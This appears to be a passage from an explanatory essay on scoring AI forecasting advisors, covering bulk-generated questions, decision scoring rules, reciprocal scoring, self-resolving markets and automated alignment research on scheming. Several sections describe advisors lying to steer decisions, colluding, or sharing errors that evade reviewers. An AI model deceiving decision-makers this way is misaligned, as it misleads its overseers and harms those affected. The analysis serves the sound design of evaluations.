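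Finally, a model may copy human forecasts that it finds online or saw in training. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the old market prices and measuring how much it improves on them. They have no proof that any of these leaks inflated published scores, and rankings may stay the same if a leak helps every model equally. But the absolute error rate matters for high-stakes use, so a leak that leaves the ranking unchanged can still make an unsafe advisor look safe enough.

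### Questions made in bulk

Another response to slow feedback is to write many new questions that resolve soon. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the company FutureSearch finished resolving 1,499 such questions in January 2026, a few months after its AI agents wrote them. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,000 news articles and 500 company revenue forecasts. Other agents rejected drafts that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to check, and a last step removed duplicates, leaving about one draft in nine.

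Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer, and a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in on the 131 questions where they disagreed. To check the results, a human forecaster resolved 100 random questions. The system had given two wrong yes-or-no answers and had answered two other questions that it should have cancelled because the required data did not exist. From this sample, FutureSearch estimates that the system is wrong 4.9 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 9.8 percent). It also estimates that 3.9 percent of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus.

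Such error rates do little harm to rankings of models on ordinary questions, but they matter more for rare disasters. If the resolver reverses 2 percent of answers at random, it will record a yes about 3 percent of the time for an event with a 1 percent chance. An advisor then gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 3 percent. A single false yes on a heavily weighted question could also ruin an honest advisor's score.

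The agents had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. They wrongly resolved a question about whether the United States would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because finding no news about it didn't show whether it had happened. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but people should still check the questions with the most weight. Checking by hand with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking the 100 questions with the most weight would take about 22 hours.

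Probably few of these questions are consequential in the sense that matters for a track record. FutureSearch wanted consequential questions, but it judged them by topic, such as regulation, court cases and the war in Gaza. Its list of desirable qualities makes timely resolution a primary aim and relevance to decisions a secondary one. Some questions are about grave events, such as whether a NATO country would shoot down a crewed Russian aircraft. Others are about whether Coco Gauff would be the tennis player of the year or whether Bulgaria would have eight new fighter jets by New Year's Eve. Outside experts accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149 questions and called 17 percent trivial or otherwise uninteresting, but they were not asked what anyone would do with the answers.

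All the questions also had to resolve by the end of December 2025, about three months after the agents wrote them. Large institutions seldom act that fast, so questions about whether an announced plan would happen in time almost always resolved as no. Generating questions in bulk can therefore make a track record less dependent on luck, but not less biased towards the short term. An evaluator could do better by starting from real decisions and asking the agents to find events in the next few months that those decisions depend on.

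According to FutureSearch, perhaps the most promising extension is to questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" These are closer to what decision-makers ask, but once they choose a policy, they cannot see what would have happened under the alternative.

### When following the advice hides the answer

Counting a heeded warning as a false alarm penalizes the advisor for being useful. Sometimes the evaluator can avoid this by checking a fact that the decision doesn't change. If a manufacturer recalls its heaters because of a fire warning, there will be no fires to show whether the warning was right, but engineers can take the heaters apart and look for the fault.

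Where no such fact exists, the advisor can forecast the result of each possible action. But as Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an evaluator can check only the forecast for the chosen action. This can reward an advisor for steering the decision.

Suppose a city can fight an outbreak with vaccination or with travel limits. The advisor believes vaccination has a 60 percent chance of ending the outbreak within a month and travel limits have a 10 percent chance. The city always picks the option with the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the city vaccinates, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that vaccination has only a 5 percent chance, the city chooses travel limits, and the advisor's expected score improves to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The advisor gains by recommending the worse policy because its failure is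 easier to predict, and the false forecast about vaccination is never tested because the city doesn't vaccinate.

A decision scoring rule removes this incentive by making the choice partly random. The city might follow the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the lower one 1 percent of the time. It then divides the Brier score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. With φₖ for that probability and Sₖ for the expected Brier score on action k, the advisor's expected score is

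Σ φₖ × (Sₖ/φₖ) = Σ Sₖ.

The probabilities cancel out, so the advisor can't gain by changing them. In the example, honesty gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the lie about vaccination gives 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, which is worse.

In a decision market, many forecasters trade on the result of each possible action before the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the best-looking action can fail to reward honest forecasts. To avoid this, the decision maker can choose at random, giving the best-looking action most of the probability and every other action some chance.

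Choosing at random costs more when the stakes are higher. If ending the outbreak within a month is worth $100 million, a 1 percent chance of choosing travel limits costs an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million = $500,000. For a shop choosing between two advertisements, with success worth $100, the same rule costs 50 cents. The city could cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, which would cut the cost to $5,000. But few cities face even ten such decisions, and the city would test the lower forecast only once in 10,000 decisions on average, then multiply that forecast's score by 10,000 when it did.

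The city must also be willing to follow the draw. If the draw selects travel limits, officials must withhold a vaccine that they expect to work while people fall ill. Most would probably refuse, and many people would say they were right to. But an advisor that predicts this refusal will put the real chance of the unfavoured action at zero, and will again have a reason to lie. Medical trials do assign treatments at random, but generally when doctors are unsure which is better, and nobody wants to randomize after an advisor has given a confident warning.

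Each way of avoiding the lottery has a drawback. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) also considers asking an expert to recommend an action. If the city pays the advisor only when the outbreak ends, the advisor does best by recommending the action it thinks most likely to end the outbreak. But this doesn't test the advisor's probabilities, and one success or failure is little evidence of its skill.

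The city could also consult two advisors with the same knowledge, score each by how much it beats the other, and choose the option with the highest forecast from either. If one advisor lies by giving vaccination a low forecast, the city still chooses vaccination because the other advisor forecasts 60 percent, and the lie lowers the first advisor's score. This fails if the advisors collude, or if they are copies of one model and tell the same lie.

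Observing other cities can't replace randomness, because cities may choose a policy for reasons connected with the result. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during COVID-19. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are rising, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. A decision-maker needs to know what would happen if the government imposed the mandate now and everything else stayed the same, which nobody can observe.

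### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a method for questions whose answers take years or never come. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, each person's best prediction of that team's median is their own best estimate of the truth.

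Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful work, only the answer of 500 million remains stable, assuming that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

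The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore what only they know. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Fifty copies of one AI model would be much less reassuring, since they would tend to find or miss the same article.

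In their first experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. The table gives the typical error relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

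| Basis for prizes | Error of central estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting reality for central estimates, and slightly worse for full ranges. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting forecasters better than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest than predicting their equals would. The experiment is therefore good evidence for scoring an ordinary advisor against a better one, but weaker evidence for letting the best advisors score each other.

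The second experiment, in August 2020, did use equals. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15 percent on average.

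The baseline forecast, which assumed no sudden change of policy, shows that such agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The two teams' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the reported number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The forecasters had given fairly wide ranges, and the 2020 figure was near their 75th percentile, so this was not a terrible miss. But anyone who had predicted the true numbers would have scored poorly, because the prize depended on the other team's forecasts.

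Nobody can calculate such an error for the policies themselves. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, including the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. The forecasters had ranked these as the best single policy, but the version they ranked was stricter than most real orders. Two teams that read the same epidemiological models can agree closely because the models are right or because both teams relied on the same mistake.

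### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving prediction market replaces the other team with whoever forecasts last. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each give a probability. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

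r ln(p/p′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)),

where p is their own forecast, p′ the one before it and r the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80 percent and loses 0.17 if it is 40 percent. People who merely repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, so a market in which everybody lazily agrees pays nobody except those on the flat fee.

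The final forecast can be used in place of the true answer because its maker has seen all the forecasts before it, including many made after the one being scored. A forecaster might try to mislead later forecasters, but the effect of the lie fades if enough of them have information of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. If each forecaster has one clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time, the formula requires 45 later forecasters to keep the gap between an honest belief and the expected final forecast below one percentage point.

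The proof requires the clues to be independent once the truth is given. Forty-five AI advisors that learned from largely the same text don't have 45 independent clues. If a popular but false claim appears throughout their training data, each new forecast seems to confirm the one before, and they all earn rewards. An advisor with evidence against the claim loses money unless it can persuade the advisors who forecast after it. Traders in ordinary prediction markets also share mistakes, but those who bet against a mistake are eventually paid when the outcome is known.

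The design has only theoretical support so far, and Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. Self-resolving markets in general have some experimental support. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found them practically as accurate as otherwise identical markets that paid out on real events. The suggested reason is that traders settle on taking the question at face value. That convention may be less secure when a trader profits from the answer itself. A company that wants its product rated safe could buy until the price indicated that it was, and real accidents would not affect the payout.

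Researchers have also tried peer prediction, the underlying idea, on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a judge who is honest but may be weaker than the models tries to predict one model's answer. A second model scores well if seeing its answer improves the judge's prediction. The paper reports that this scoring method resists deception, even when the judge would be easy to fool directly. But a false belief that both models hold can improve the judge's predictions as much as a true one.

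### AI research that nobody can check

Shared error is most dangerous where AI systems would advise on the safety of other AI systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe. The research would end with a probability that the new system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The stakes of this forecast are enormous, and developers can't safely check it by releasing the system and waiting.

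When answers take years or never come, people have to rely on indicators such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on such tasks, so research that people have approved can still contain serious errors. Training makes this worse because, if developers reward agents for work that reviewers like, the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers don't notice. This can happen even if every agent is honest.

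More research doesn't necessarily help either, because papers can all be wrong for the same reason, just as two advisors can. Suppose ten papers conclude that the new system is safe, but all of them are wrong if one shared assumption is false. If that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the ten papers justify at most 90 percent confidence that the system is safe. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

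One proposed solution is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. But Bowkis and colleagues note that developers can't measure whether it has unless they can evaluate the real task. Another proposal is to break a judgement into smaller ones, for instance through debate between AI systems. Some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and nobody has a satisfactory way to recombine them when their errors are related.

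They suggest developing better methods on tasks where somebody knows the answer, such as questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist, or research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. Evaluators could use the same tasks to measure how often AI advisors make the same mistakes. If advisors from different developers agreed on 1,000 such questions and 50 of the agreed answers were wrong, their agreement on a question without a known answer would justify at most about 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes the advisors are no more likely to be wrong together on questions nobody can check.
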